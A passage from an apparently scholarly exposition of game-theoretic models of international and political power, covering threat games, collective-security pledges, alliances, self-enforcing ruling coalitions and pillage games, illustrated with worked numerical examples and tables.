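| Threaten B at once | 130 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Eliminate D, then threaten B | 130 | 50 | 80 | 0 |

Only D loses. A finishes with the same amount under both plans, C gains 20 units, and even B does better than it would have as the first victim.

The plan is risky for C because it works only if A remembers it. Once D is gone, B and C have 80 units each, and A has no more reason to attack B with C than to attack C with B. B and C could also combine against A. If states look only at current holdings, C cannot count on A's help in the second attack and may become the victim itself. Assuming that strategies ignore history simplifies the mathematics, but it also weakens conspiracies that depend on partners staying together after their first success.

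Small essential states are harder to eliminate because they have something to offer. In the system where A, B, C, D and E hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, E can respond to an attack by giving A 30 units, which brings A to 150 immediately. But B can offer A a two-stage plan. They first divide E's 40 units equally, so that A has 140 and B has 70. They then threaten D, which gives A the ten units it still needs. A again finishes with 150, and B has 20 units more than if A had accepted E's gift.

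A should be indifferent between the two offers if it is patient and certain that B's plan will work. If it has any doubt about the second stage, or prefers to have the resources sooner, it will take E's gift. E's survival therefore depends on A's doubt or impatience, even though E is essential and no state starts with more than 40 percent of all resources.

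## Alliances and collective punishment of aggressors

In the threat game, states base their decisions only on current holdings, so an aggressor whose threat fails is not punished later for having tried. Niou and Ordeshook also considered states that keep track of who has misbehaved. In the resulting equilibrium, called collective security, every state follows a pledge to threaten nobody, refuse to join anyone else's threat, and help punish any state that breaks the pledge. A state that does not help punish a violator has also broken the pledge, and the others should punish it too.

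If every state keeps the pledge, no resources change hands. Niou and Ordeshook show that the pledge can sustain the status quo when at least four states are essential and the partners invited to join a threat must answer simultaneously. Unlike balancing, the pledge can do this even if no state is close to holding half of the resources.

### Why an invited partner refuses

In a system of five states, A to E hold 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 units of resources. The total, R, is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. A can win with B, with C, or with D and E together, and B and C can win with either D or E. Each state is needed in at least one of these coalitions, so all five are essential.

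Suppose A invites C and D to attack B and divide its 80 units, with 50 for A and 15 each for C and D. The three of them hold 200 units and would certainly win. The attack goes ahead only if both partners accept, and each has to answer without knowing what the other will do. C's choice looks like this:

| | D refuses | D accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C refuses | No attack; C keeps 60 | No attack; C keeps 60 and D faces punishment |
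| C accepts | No attack; the others punish C, which can fall to 10 | The attack goes ahead; B buys off A, and C keeps 60 |

Even when both accept, C does not get its 15 units, because B can respond by giving A 50 units, which brings A to half of all resources and ends the conflict. C would collect its share only if B failed to respond. C therefore has very little to gain by accepting, and it would lose 50 units if it were the only one to accept.

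If C accepts and D refuses, C loses 50 units because the others can turn A against it. A and C have both broken the pledge, but together they hold 160 units to the others' 140, so the others cannot punish both at once. They can, however, pardon A and invite it to help punish C. C can then save itself only by giving A the 50 units that bring A to 150, half of the total. A has no reason to stand by C, since nobody will let A have more than 150 in any case.

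D is in even more danger if it accepts alone. B, C and E hold 160 units and can punish D without A's help. D cannot appease A by giving it resources, because A needs 50 more units to reach half of all resources and D has only 40. D could propose an attack on another state, but every state it could ask has pledged to refuse.

If C and D both refuse, the other four states turn against A. They hold 200 units to A's 100, and A loses least by giving B 70 units and keeping 30. A therefore does better not to make the proposal.

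Later theory also uses the idea of pardoning one offender to punish another. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) studies groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. It finds that simple scapegoat schemes can deter a coalition from misbehaving if its members' interests differ even slightly, while schemes that punish everyone symmetrically cannot. If the others in the five-state example tried to punish A and C equally, they would fail, because the two would have every reason to stay together and together they would win.

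### Where the pledge gives way

C refuses because it might be the only partner to accept. That reason no longer applies when A needs only one partner, as it always does in a three-state system. If A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 units, C's acceptance is enough to start A's attack on B, and only B is left to punish C. C keeps its 80 units whether it accepts or refuses, so it neither gains nor risks anything by accepting.

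Cases of this kind can still arise with four or more essential states. In the five-state example, A could leave D out and invite only C, since A and C together hold 160 units. B would again give A 50 units, C would keep its 60, and no state could punish C afterwards. The pledge is still an equilibrium because C gains nothing by breaking it, but A fails to gain the 50 units only because C is willing to refuse when it is indifferent.

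The pledge is even weaker in the four-state system of 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, where the smallest state is inessential. The two largest states can divide its 40 units between them and both gain, and the other states have too few resources to punish them.

The pledge also weakens if partners answer in sequence. Suppose C answers A's invitation first and D hears the answer. If C has accepted, D no longer risks being the only one to accept. Its acceptance would start the attack and make it part of a coalition with 200 units, which the others cannot punish. D may still refuse, since B's gift to A would leave D with 40 units either way. But the outcome now depends on how D breaks this tie, and a small chance that B will not respond in time could lead D to accept. C can foresee this, which makes C more willing to accept.

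Niou and Ordeshook acknowledge in their 1991 article that the collective security equilibrium is "not always strong" and not necessarily perfect. A strong equilibrium survives even when several states can change their strategies together. Requiring C and D to answer A simultaneously protects B much less if they can talk first.

An equilibrium is perfect if every state would want to carry out its part at each point in the game, including points that should never arise. Punishment makes this condition hard to meet. When the others punish A for a proposal that nobody accepted, A transfers 70 units to B, and C, D and E get nothing, so those three might prefer to overlook the offence. The rule against standing aside is meant to prevent this, but states have to enforce that rule too, and they may again have nothing to gain.

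Under the majority limit, the other states cannot defeat those that have broken the pledge if the violators stay together and hold half of all resources between them. The pledge then protects nobody, and each state has to rely again on the threats and counteroffers of balancing. Punishment can itself leave one state with half of all resources. When C transfers 50 units to A, A ends up with half, even though it made the original proposal. After that, the others cannot punish any state unless A agrees to help.

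### Alliances as pledges among a few

In their 1994 paper on alliances, Niou and Ordeshook apply the same idea to part of the system. The members of an alliance pledge not to threaten each other and to punish any member that does, but they promise outsiders nothing. The main effect of an alliance in this model is to rule out certain attacks, because some of the states needed to carry them out have promised not to, whereas alliances are usually seen as a way to combine strength. A division of the states into alliances is stable if no state would do better by joining a different alliance or by belonging to none.

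In the five-state example, suppose A allies with D, B allies with C, and E stays on its own. Each alliance has 140 units, so neither can win alone. Without the alliances, A and C could attack B, which would have to give up 50 units, or B, C and D could attack A, which would have to give up 70. The alliances rule out both attacks. They greatly benefit A and B, the likely victims, but do little for C and D, which would have kept their holdings anyway as attackers.

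The division is stable in the sense that neither small partner does better by leaving. If C deserts B, A gains 50 units and C gains nothing. If D deserts A, B gains 70 and D gains nothing. But the division is less solid than it looks, because the large states depend on small ones that do not much care who wins.

An alliance of two also has no third member to punish a traitor. If A turned on D, D would have to look outside the alliance for help. D could join B and C, and the three would hold 180 units. A rival alliance therefore helps to deter A from betraying D.

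An alliance between A and B against the other three states is vulnerable to counteroffers, even though the two hold 180 units between them and could each finish with exactly 150 by taking everything from C, D and E. Suppose they begin with E and plan to take ten units each. E can invite A to join it and D in attacking B instead. The smallest transfer that would save B is 50 units to A, which would leave B with 30. E can also invite B and C to attack A, which would have to give B 70 units and would also be left with 30. A would gain far more from the first offer, and B from the second, than ten of E's units, so one of the two largest states has good reason to desert the alliance and the other stands to lose most of what it has.

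Threatening all three small states at once works no better for B. Together, the victims can give A 50 units, which satisfies A and leaves B with its original resources. The largest states cannot safely combine against the small ones because each is the other's most valuable target.

In these divisions, each state belongs to a single bloc. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) instead treats each alliance as a link between two countries, so a country can have two allies that are not allied with each other. A network is war-stable only if no two countries would both benefit from adding an alliance and no country has an incentive to drop one. Alliances also take resources to maintain, so countries drop any they do not need. C would probably drop its alliance with B, since it does little for C.

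### Which states can hold the balance

When A and D face B and C, E is the balancer. Neither alliance can win without it, and either can win with it, although E has only 20 of the 300 units. Whatever its size, a state outside two opposing alliances can make either of them win exactly when both hold less than half of all resources. Each alliance is then weaker than its rival and the balancer combined.

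Any of the five states could be in this position. There are five ways to divide B, C, D and E into two sides with fewer than 150 units each, counting a single state as a side, so A could be the balancer in five divisions. B and C could each be the balancer in three, and D and E could each be the balancer in one. D could be the balancer only when A and E, with 120 units, face B and C, with 140.

Leaving aside exact ties, a state could be a balancer if and only if it is essential, meaning that it can turn some losing group into a winning one by joining it. Without that state, the group has less than half of the total resources, and so do the states outside the enlarged group, so these are the two sides that a balancer needs. In the system of 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, the 40-unit state is inessential because any division of the other three puts at least 140 units on one side, which is more than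 half of the total of 260.

A state that can hold the balance may not want to preserve it. Suppose A is the balancer between B with C and D with E. A could join D and E in a threat against B and collect 50 units, so it has a strong reason to upset the balance. E has no such reason when it is the balancer. Whichever side it joined, the victim would cede resources to A or B, and E would still have 20 units. A small state is therefore a more trustworthy balancer, but also a less eager one, since it gains nothing by helping others. E does have some protection, because neither alliance can let the other absorb it and reach 160 units.

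### What balancing and punishment ask of states

Balancing requires very little trust. Each state assumes that its partners will desert for a better offer, and victims survive because this assumption is correct. Collective security depends on C believing that D will refuse A's invitation and that the others will punish C if it accepts. If C stops believing this, the arrangement can collapse without any change in the distribution of resources.

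Balancing and collective security can both be equilibria of the same game, so resources alone do not determine which one states will follow. *Less Filling, Tastes Great* (Niou and Ordeshook 1994) argues that research should concentrate on how countries coordinate on one equilibrium and signal their commitment to its strategies. Their 1991 article gives international institutions a critical role in keeping collective security stable, because that equilibrium is the more fragile of the two.

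Niou and Ordeshook use this to try to settle a dispute between two schools of international relations. Realists hold that states care about how much they have relative to rivals, while neoliberals hold that they care about absolute gains and can therefore cooperate more easily. Niou and Ordeshook think a state's goal depends on the equilibrium. Under balancing, a state has to watch its share of resources because its survival may depend on it. Under collective security, its sovereignty is safe, and it can pursue wealth without worrying that a neighbour is gaining more. The second claim seems right as long as no neighbour is approaching half of all resources. A state that ignored shares might find out too late that the others could no longer punish an aggressor.

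The two arrangements also need different information. A state that saves itself with a gift must know everyone's exact holdings but does not need to know about the past. Punishers can use rougher estimates unless the offenders hold close to half of all resources, but they must know who proposed an attack, who accepted, and who failed to help with earlier punishments.

Secret deals are therefore a particular problem for collective security. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* finds that public payments divide coalition partners, but secret payments undermine the incentives that future rewards and punishments create. In the paper's applications, only outcomes in the core of the one-round game can be sustained when payments are secret. The core of the simple majority game is empty when every actor holds less than half of the resources. If the result carries over to that game, punishment could not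 protect any division of resources when payments are secret.

Both arrangements sometimes require states to act when they have nothing to gain. Under balancing, a small state may have to join a counterthreat whose gains all go to a larger state. Under collective security, C, D and E have to help punish A although only B collects. The pledge at least gives them a motive, but only if they believe the others will punish them for standing aside. In these examples, states also lose nothing by fighting. If they lost even a little, a victim fighting for survival would still resist, but a punisher with nothing at stake would have a reason to stay out.

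## Coalition members who fear each other

Attacks in the threat game usually fail because the victim wins over one of the attackers. A coalition can also fail to form because its potential members expect to become each other's next victims. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) model this fear in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*. Their actors are people or factions competing to rule a country or run a committee, and none can make a binding promise about what it will do after a victory.

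### One elimination after another

Each actor has a fixed amount of power, and there is a separate prize to divide, such as a country's revenue. A coalition can eliminate everyone else if it holds more than a share α of the current group's power. In the simplest case α is 1/2, an ordinary majority. Eliminated actors never come back. The survivors can then eliminate some of their own members under the same rule, and this repeats until no coalition with enough power to eliminate others wants to. Acemoglu and colleagues call the remaining actors the ultimate ruling coalition, and these actors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

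Winners in this model do not take over the losers' power, so the total shrinks with each elimination. An actor that starts with less than half of the power can therefore end up with more than half of what is left. Before joining a coalition, an actor has to check whether a partner could gain a majority this way.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition strong enough to eliminate the rest. The definition is recursive but not circular, because a single actor is always self-enforcing and one can work up from there to pairs, trios and larger groups. If the whole group is self-enforcing, everyone survives. If not, the ultimate ruling coalition is the weakest self-enforcing coalition strong enough to win. Its members prefer it because each gets a bigger share of the prize than in any stronger coalition. The outcome is unique as long as no two coalitions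 have exactly equal power.

Under majority rule, two actors with unequal power cannot form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger one can eliminate the weaker. Three actors can form one, for example when A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A and B could eliminate C, and if they then stayed together, A's share of the prize would rise from 3/12 to 3/7. But B would eliminate A next, so A refuses. A and B each refuse to join C for the same reason, so all three survive.

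This also changes the result about the core, which is empty in the ordinary majority game. Acemoglu and colleagues let a coalition impose only divisions it could sustain afterwards. B and C would like to exclude A and take 4/9 and 5/9 of the prize, but they can't impose that division because C would go on to take everything. The core then contains exactly one division, in which A, B and C get 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12.

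### When the strongest actor goes and when it stays

When D is added with a power of 10, the total rises to 22, and D has about 45 percent of it. A, B and C eliminate D, because their combined power of 12 is enough to do so and they know they will not turn on each other afterwards. D cannot save itself by inviting two of them to turn on the third, because it has more power than any two of them combined and would eliminate them next.

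In Niou and Ordeshook's threat game, D would survive with the same distribution of resources. D can form a winning coalition with any one of the others, so all four actors are essential, and D could make a counteroffer that one of its attackers would accept. In this model, D has nothing to offer because it cannot transfer power and nobody would believe its promises.

If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10 instead, the actor with 10 survives and the actor with 2 is eliminated. The three strongest actors have 21 units together, and none of them has more than half of that. In every other trio, one member has more than the other two combined. The weakest actor is essential in the earlier sense, since it and the strongest have 12 of the 23 units. It could also complete a majority with the actors that have 4 and 7. Being essential does not protect it, because the largest member of either coalition would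 eliminate it afterwards.

Adding a fifth actor, E, with a power of 20 to the four actors with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 makes everyone safe. E holds 20 of the 42 units. If any one of the others disappeared, E would have more than half of what remained and could eliminate the rest, so nobody will help E remove anyone. The other four have 22 units and could remove E. But D knows that A, B and C would then remove D, as they did in the four-actor case, so D refuses, and the other three have only 12 units between them.

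Acemoglu and colleagues prove a rule that covers both cases with A, B and C. Suppose the strongest actor has less power than all the others combined, but would have more if the weakest one left. Then either everyone survives or the strongest actor is eliminated, because no smaller coalition that includes it can hold together. This happens when the strongest actor falls short of half of the total by less than half of the weakest actor's power. D and E were each one unit short, and the weakest actor had 3 units. Whether such an actor survives depends on whether the others could trust each other without it.

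The majority limit therefore needs qualifying. The four weaker actors could remove E, as the limit implies, but they do not because one of them fears what would follow. E still cannot eliminate anyone. Fear protects the weaker actors from E as well as E from them, and comparing only 22 with 20 would show neither effect.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, note that a 2008 paper on the model used these five powers to describe Joseph Stalin's succession. Stalin is E, the security chief Lavrenty Beria is D, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin are the other three. After Stalin died in 1953, the three weaker men removed Beria, as the model predicts. The numbers were presumably chosen to fit the story, so this is more an illustration than a test. The model also implies that a trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 should be stable, but by 1958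 Khrushchev had pushed out the other two.

One possible reason is that holding the top post made Khrushchev stronger, whereas power in the basic model is fixed. Egorov and Sonin describe a variant in which the leader's faction gains power every period. If three factions start with 3, 4 and 5 units of power and the strongest leads, gaining one unit per period, it has 6 of 13 units in the second period and 7 of 14 in the third. The other two factions need to replace the leader while they can still outvote it, and in the best equilibrium the weakest faction takes over the leadership. They do not eliminate the old leader, because that would leave the two of them facing each other.

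### Why gaining power can be dangerous

In this model, gaining power can get an actor excluded from the ruling coalition, whereas in the threat game greater size was often a bargaining advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The actors with 2, 20 and 21 form the ruling coalition, because they are the weakest winning trio in which no member outweighs the other two combined. If the strongest actor's power rises from 21 to 40, which is a rise from 31 to 46 percent of the total, the actors with 10, 15 and 20 form the ruling coalition instead and the strongest actor is eliminated.

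An actor might therefore want to give up some of its power. In the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, D would have to cut its power to just under 5 to join the ruling coalition. It would then replace C, since A and B would prefer the slightly weaker partner. But C would then have the same reason to disarm. Disarming also works only if the others can see it and believe it is permanent, which is itself a form of commitment.

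Being very weak does not protect an actor either. Adding actors with negligible power to a group does not change its ruling coalition, so the newcomers are always left out. For example, an actor with a power of 0.1 who joined the group of 3, 4 and 5 would be excluded.

### Why 1, 3, 7 and 15 are safe numbers

When actors have nearly equal power, the size of the group determines whether everyone survives. Everyone survives in a group of one or three, but not in a group of two. In a group of four or five, any three members have a majority and can stay together afterwards, so they eliminate the others. In a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power, so they can eliminate the other three.

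The next safe number is seven, because in a group of that size three actors are too few to win, and a coalition of four, five or six would break up after winning. Every group of 8 to 14 contains a winning coalition of seven, so the next safe number is 15. Each number in the series is twice the previous one plus one, which gives the formula 2<sup>m</sup> − 1.

The actors do not have to be very similar for this to work. It is enough for their proportional deviations from some common level to add up to less than one. For example, seven actors could each be up to about 14 percent above or below that level.

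When members have exactly equal power, the safe sizes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Egorov and Sonin describe a club of oligarchs who each have one vote and can expel members by majority. A club of two is safe because neither member can outvote the other, so any two members of a club of three can expel the third without putting themselves at risk. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, but this depends on power being at least slightly unequal. That assumption is reasonable for armed factions but poor for two officials who have equal votes and obey the voting rules.

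Groups of a safe size are also fragile. Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition loses that property if any one actor is added or removed. An addition breaks it because either the existing members are stronger than the newcomer and can expel it, or the newcomer is stronger and can expel everyone else. A removal also breaks it. If the smaller coalition were self-enforcing, adding the member back would break it, so the original coalition could not have been self-enforcing. For example, if one of seven nearly equal actors dies, the three strongest survivors can eliminate the other three. Small changes in power are much less dangerous, since they leave the ruling coalition unchanged unless two opposing groups were almost tied in power.

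### A higher threshold can make an actor less safe

If α is higher, a coalition needs more power to eliminate anyone, which seems to protect possible victims. But a higher α also protects the members of a small coalition from each other, which makes them more willing to act.

In the group of 3, 4 and 5, A refuses to join B under majority rule because B would have 4/7 of their combined power and could eliminate A. If α is 0.575, B's 4/7, or about 0.571, is no longer enough. A and B together have 7/12 of the total, or about 0.583, which is still enough to eliminate C. They can now trust each other, so C goes. Acemoglu and colleagues use this case to prove that a higher threshold can shrink the ruling coalition. Working through the other values of α gives a surprisingly irregular pattern:

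| Share of power needed | Who goes |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 55.6 percent | nobody |
| 55.6 to 57.1 percent | A, with 3 |
| 57.1 to 58.3 percent | C, with 5 |
| 58.3 to 62.5 percent | A, with 3 |
| 62.5 to 66.7 percent | B, with 4 |
| 66.7 to 75 percent | A, with 3 |
| above 75 percent | nobody |

Every actor is in danger at some threshold. The pattern is simpler for three nearly equal actors. All are safe at one half, one is eliminated if the threshold is from slightly above one half to two-thirds, and all are safe again above two-thirds.

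A threshold is certain to protect every actor only if the weakest actor is safe even from all the other actors combined. The threshold must therefore be 75 percent if the weakest actor has a quarter of the power, and 99 percent if it has 1 percent. A 99 percent threshold is close to giving every actor a veto.

### Does fear really hold coalitions back?

The restraint in these examples depends on foresight. If A were short-sighted, it would join B against C for the promised 3/7 of the prize and then lose everything. Mark Antony, who stood aside in 36 BC while Octavian removed Lepidus, lost to Octavian at Actium five years later.

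Jandoc and Juarez (2019) studied this kind of coalition formation in a laboratory. Their players behaved rationally, especially when they knew that many of their opponents were using short-sighted strategies. With experience, the players became more strategic and came closer to the model's predictions for farsighted actors. This is encouraging for the model, but members of a junta cannot practice beforehand. If outcomes are uncertain, even a farsighted actor might take the risk.

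Coalition members may show restraint because they fear outsiders, as well as because they fear each other. In *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009), actors care only about their rank, and an expelled actor can join a new coalition. One example has seven actors of nearly equal power, numbered from strongest to weakest. Actors 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the top coalition. The last three would each move up a place if they dropped actor 1, but actor 1 could then join 2, 4 and 6 in a coalition that would outrank them, so they keep it. Piccione and Razin also find that removing the most powerful actor breaks up the ruling coalition, and that almost all of its members fall sharply in rank.

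Evidence from real governments is suggestive but indirect. Egorov and Sonin cite Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi, who found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size. This fits a model in which ruling coalitions are often larger than they need to be to win. But a leader might also include many groups simply to avoid rebellions. The model also predicts that very small groups should be left out, so it counts against the model if they too receive a proportional share.

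### What binding promises would change

If D doesn't act against E because it fears what would follow victory, a binding promise among the weaker actors should remove that fear. Acemoglu and colleagues test this by adding a stage at the start in which some actors can form a party. Its members are bound together permanently and play the rest of the game as one actor. In this version, the winning coalition with the least total power forms a party and rules. The next table applies this result to the earlier examples.

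| Powers | Survivors without promises | Survivors with a binding party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 4, 5 | all three | 3 and 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | all five | 3, 4, 5 and 10 |

Once actors can make promises, D in the five-actor group no longer has to fear A, B and C, and the four of them remove E. But promises also let the actors with 3 and 4 units remove the one with 5, which was safe when nobody could trust anybody. In the group of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest actor is no longer the victim. It becomes the strongest actor's ideal partner, because their combined 12 units are barely more than half the total, and the two middle actors lose instead.

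Promises of this kind cannot increase the total power of the survivors. The coalition that rules without promises is already a winning one, so it has at least as much power as the weakest winning coalition. This result comes from a model with quite different rules from Wagner's, but it supports his conclusion that states might be less secure if they could make binding agreements.

The result depends on who makes promises to whom. If all the actors bound themselves never to eliminate anyone, they would all be safe. But a winning coalition can do better by binding only its own members and eliminating the rest. An authority that enforced every agreement would enforce such agreements too. To protect everyone, it would have to refuse to enforce them or forbid elimination altogether.

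Strong political institutions usually provide some enforcement of pacts among coalition members and some protection for those left out. For Egorov and Sonin, the essential difference between democracies and dictatorships is the commitments that established procedures and independent courts make possible. They also note that coalitions in a democracy can form and dissolve repeatedly, whereas in their model of dictatorship an eliminated actor cannot return. A party left out of a democratic government keeps its seats and can join the next one. Narrow coalitions are thus easier to hold together under strong institutions and much less dangerous to those outside them. The results of the party-formation game describe actors who can enforce a pact among themselves but have no protection from other people's pacts.

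Whether institutions are weak or strong also matters for the assumption that survivors share the prize in proportion to their power. Acemoglu and colleagues support this assumption with studies of coalition governments, where a party's share of cabinet posts closely follows its share of parliamentary seats. Those parties can rely on procedures that a junta lacks. If a junta's strongest member could take more than its proportional share without eliminating anyone, the others would have less to gain by keeping the group together.

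Some commitments hold without an outside enforcer. In a 2008 model by Roger Myerson, which Egorov and Sonin summarize, a leader's supporters cannot be sure that the leader will reward them after victory. The leader therefore accepts limits on its authority, and the supporters back it only as long as it respects those limits. It respects them because it continues to need their support. In the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, D could not make a similar offer to two of the others, since it would no longer need them once the third was gone.

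Actors can also redistribute their power so that they no longer need promises. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if everyone in a group is safe under majority rule and the weakest winning coalition has at least three members, that coalition can become self-enforcing by redistributing power among its members, leaving each of them better off. In the five-actor group, A and B could each give up one unit, and C would receive 1.5 units and D 0.5.

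| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power at the start | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of the prize while E remains | 7% | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Power after the transfers | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Share of the prize once E has gone | 9% | 14% | 30% | 48% |

D had refused to act against E because A, B and C would have turned on D next. After the transfers, A, B and C could still defeat D, with 11.5 units to its 10.5, but C would then outweigh A and B combined, so A and B would refuse to take part. D cannot eliminate anyone either, because it would outweigh any two partners and so nobody would join it. The four can now remove E without fearing each other, and even A and B gain despite giving up power. E would have strong reason to interfere while the transfers were under way, but it has no chance to do so under the theorem.

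## When seized wealth adds to power

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, winners eliminate their rivals without absorbing their power. Conquest usually does add to the winner's power, because a captured province brings taxes and recruits. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studied actors for whom each seizure makes the next one easier. In these pillage games, a coalition can take wealth from any weaker coalition at no cost and without risk of defeat. Unlike in the threat game, victims cannot save themselves with gifts or counteroffers.

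The assumption that seizure uses up no resources is plausible when everyone knows who would win, because the weaker side then has little reason to fight. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) gives the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates.

### One unit of wealth, one vote

Jordan (2001), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, had already analysed a version in which wealth is the only source of power. Each actor has one vote per unit of wealth, and any coalition with more than half of all wealth can take everything. Unlike in the ordinary majority game, an actor that has lost everything has no votes left to bargain with.

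Suppose there are 100 units of wealth. The core contains only two kinds of division: one actor owns everything, or two actors own 50 each. With 50 each, neither owner can act alone, a third actor with no wealth adds no power, and the two owners cannot both gain. Any other division is open to attack. An actor with more than 50 can take the rest. If nobody has more than 50 and at least three actors own something, all the others can combine against the poorest owner.

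The stable set is less strict than the core, because an attack rules out a division only if it leads to a division in the set. Jordan proved that dollar voting has exactly one stable set. It contains every division in which some actor has exactly half of the wealth, and every equal division among a number of actors that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

### Why four equal actors can leave each other alone

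Suppose A, B, C and D have 25 units each. Any three of them hold 75 and could rob the fourth. But A, B and C would all have to end up with more than 25, and no division in the stable set gives them that. If one of them had 50, the other two would need more than 50 between them, so the total would exceed 100. Splitting everything equally between two owners benefits only two of the three, and giving everything to one owner benefits only that owner.

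The three could still rob D and take a third of the wealth each. That division is outside the stable set, because any two of them could then rob the other and finish with 50 each. An actor that expects to be robbed next has good reason to leave D alone.

A fifth actor upsets this arrangement. If five actors have 20 units each, three of them can move to 50, 25 and 25. All three gain, and the new division is in the stable set because one of them has half. The same method works for any larger odd number. With an even number n, a winning coalition needs at least n/2 + 1 members. If a power of two lies between n/2 and n, a coalition of that size can take everything and divide it equally, and all its members gain. Four actors out of six can do this, for example, as can eight out of ten. Such a number always exists unless n is itself a power of two, so the safe sizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

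In the fixed-power model, exactly equal actors have the same safe sizes, and slightly unequal ones are safe in groups of 3, 7 or 15. Under dollar voting, slight inequality leaves no safe size except a single owner. If the holdings are 26, 25, 25 and 24, the first two actors together hold 51 of the 100 units and can split all 100 equally. Growth or bad luck would therefore soon upset a balance among four equal actors.

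### What bystanders expect

Under dollar voting, as in the threat game, anyone who does not join an attack in effect resists it. The 2006 game lets bystanders stay out, and a coalition only has to be stronger than its victims. When wealth is the only source of power, Jordan again finds a unique stable set. In this set, every holding is either zero or the total halved some number of times, such as 50, 25 or 12.5 units out of 100.

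The new set leaves out divisions like 50, 30 and 20. B can take C's 20 units while A stands aside, and the result, 50, 50 and 0, is in the set. If B and C have 25 each, neither can rob the other, so 50, 25 and 25 remains in the set.

But A, with 50 units, is stronger than either B or C alone. It can take B's 25 units while C stands aside, and then use its 75 units to take C's. If C foresees this, it should help B, because together they have 50 units, which is enough to stop A.

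Jordan deals with this by assuming that all actors share an expectation about which division will follow from any other. Bystanders then take sides according to where they expect a seizure to lead. Jung (2008) explains in *Spatial Pillage Game* that an expectation is consistent if actors expect only rational seizures, and expect a division to last only when no rational seizure is possible. Jordan proved that a set of divisions is stable exactly when, under some consistent expectation, they are the divisions that nobody would overturn.

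Jordan calls the stable set an "endogenous balance of power" because the actors' holdings and their beliefs about what would follow a seizure keep a division in place without any outside rule. The name can mislead, since the set also includes divisions in which one actor owns everything.

The result depends heavily on the actors' shared expectation about who would be robbed next. In the four-actor example, suppose that A, B and C rob D and that each is then equally likely to be the next victim. Each has two chances in three of finishing with 50 units, for an average of about 33, more than the 25 it started with. Actors who cared only about averages would attack. With the shared expectation, one of the three knows that it would be the next victim, so they hold back.

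In *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, Dutta and Vohra (2016) assume that expectations do not change who can rob whom. If A can rob B today, A can still do so when C fears being next. They show that two different beliefs about four equal actors can then both be consistent. The actors may believe that equality will last, or that A and B will rob D and then C, sharing equally each time, so that A and B each go from 25 to 37.5 and then to 50.

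Dutta and Vohra also apply a stricter test, in which no member of a coalition may have a better move. The second belief fails this test because, when A and B have 37.5 each and C has 25, either A or B could rob C alone, reach 62.5 and then rob its partner. The partnership therefore breaks down, and four equal actors are safe again. The next table compares the three approaches for a game with four actors.

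| Division of 100 units | Dollar voting | Wealth-only pillage game | Dutta and Vohra's stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | stable | stable | stable |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | stable | stable | stable |
| 50, 30, 20, 0 | stable | unstable | unstable |
| 50, 25, 25, 0 | stable | stable | unstable |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | stable | stable | stable |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | unstable | unstable | unstable |

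The majority limit depends on what bystanders do. In one of Dutta and Vohra's consistent patterns of belief, the strongest actor in any unequal division takes everything from one of the weakest, and repeats this until it owns everything. If the holdings are 30, 25, 25 and 20, the strongest actor can go from 30 to 50, then to 75 and then to 100. The other three could have stopped it at the beginning, when they had 70 units to its 30, but they no longer can once it has 75.

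### Half of the wealth, reached by another route

In Niou and Ordeshook's theory too, resources stop moving when one state has exactly half, because no other state can safely help it gain more. Niou and Ordeshook assume that states put survival ahead of gain. Under dollar voting, Jordan's actors want only wealth, but they also refuse to help the largest actor, because they would lose their own wealth if they did. The halt at half therefore does not depend on a special concern for survival.

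The two models differ much more in how they reach this point. In the threat game, threatened states save themselves by bringing one state up to half of the total resources. If A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units, C even keeps all 80. Under dollar voting, A and B can take C's wealth and finish with 150 each. A and C could instead take 35 units from B and finish with 150 and 85, leaving B with 65. The stable set includes both results and does not determine which will happen. Jordan's model thus has the same resting point but does not guarantee that essential actors survive.

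### When numbers count as well as wealth

A coalition may also be stronger because it has more members. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, studied the case in which the larger side always wins and wealth only breaks ties. With three actors, the stable set consists of the divisions that give 50 units to each of two actors, as in the ordinary majority game. For larger groups, Jordan and Obadia looked for symmetric stable sets, which stay the same if the actors swap names. There is exactly one such set for any odd number of actors and none for any even number from four up.

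Even a small bonus for numbers can change the wealth-only result substantially. With three actors, any equal bonus smaller than the total wealth leaves no stable set.

Suppose that, in addition to its wealth, each actor has 20 units of personal strength that nobody can take. If A has 60 units of wealth, its total strength is 80, and B and C together also have 80. The next table shows what happens as B takes more of C's wealth.

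| Wealth of A, B, C | Strength of A | Strength of those who would lose if A took everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 30, 10 | 80 | 80 (B and C) |
| 60, 39, 1 | 80 | 80 (B and C) |
| 60, 40, 0 | 80 | 60 (B alone) |

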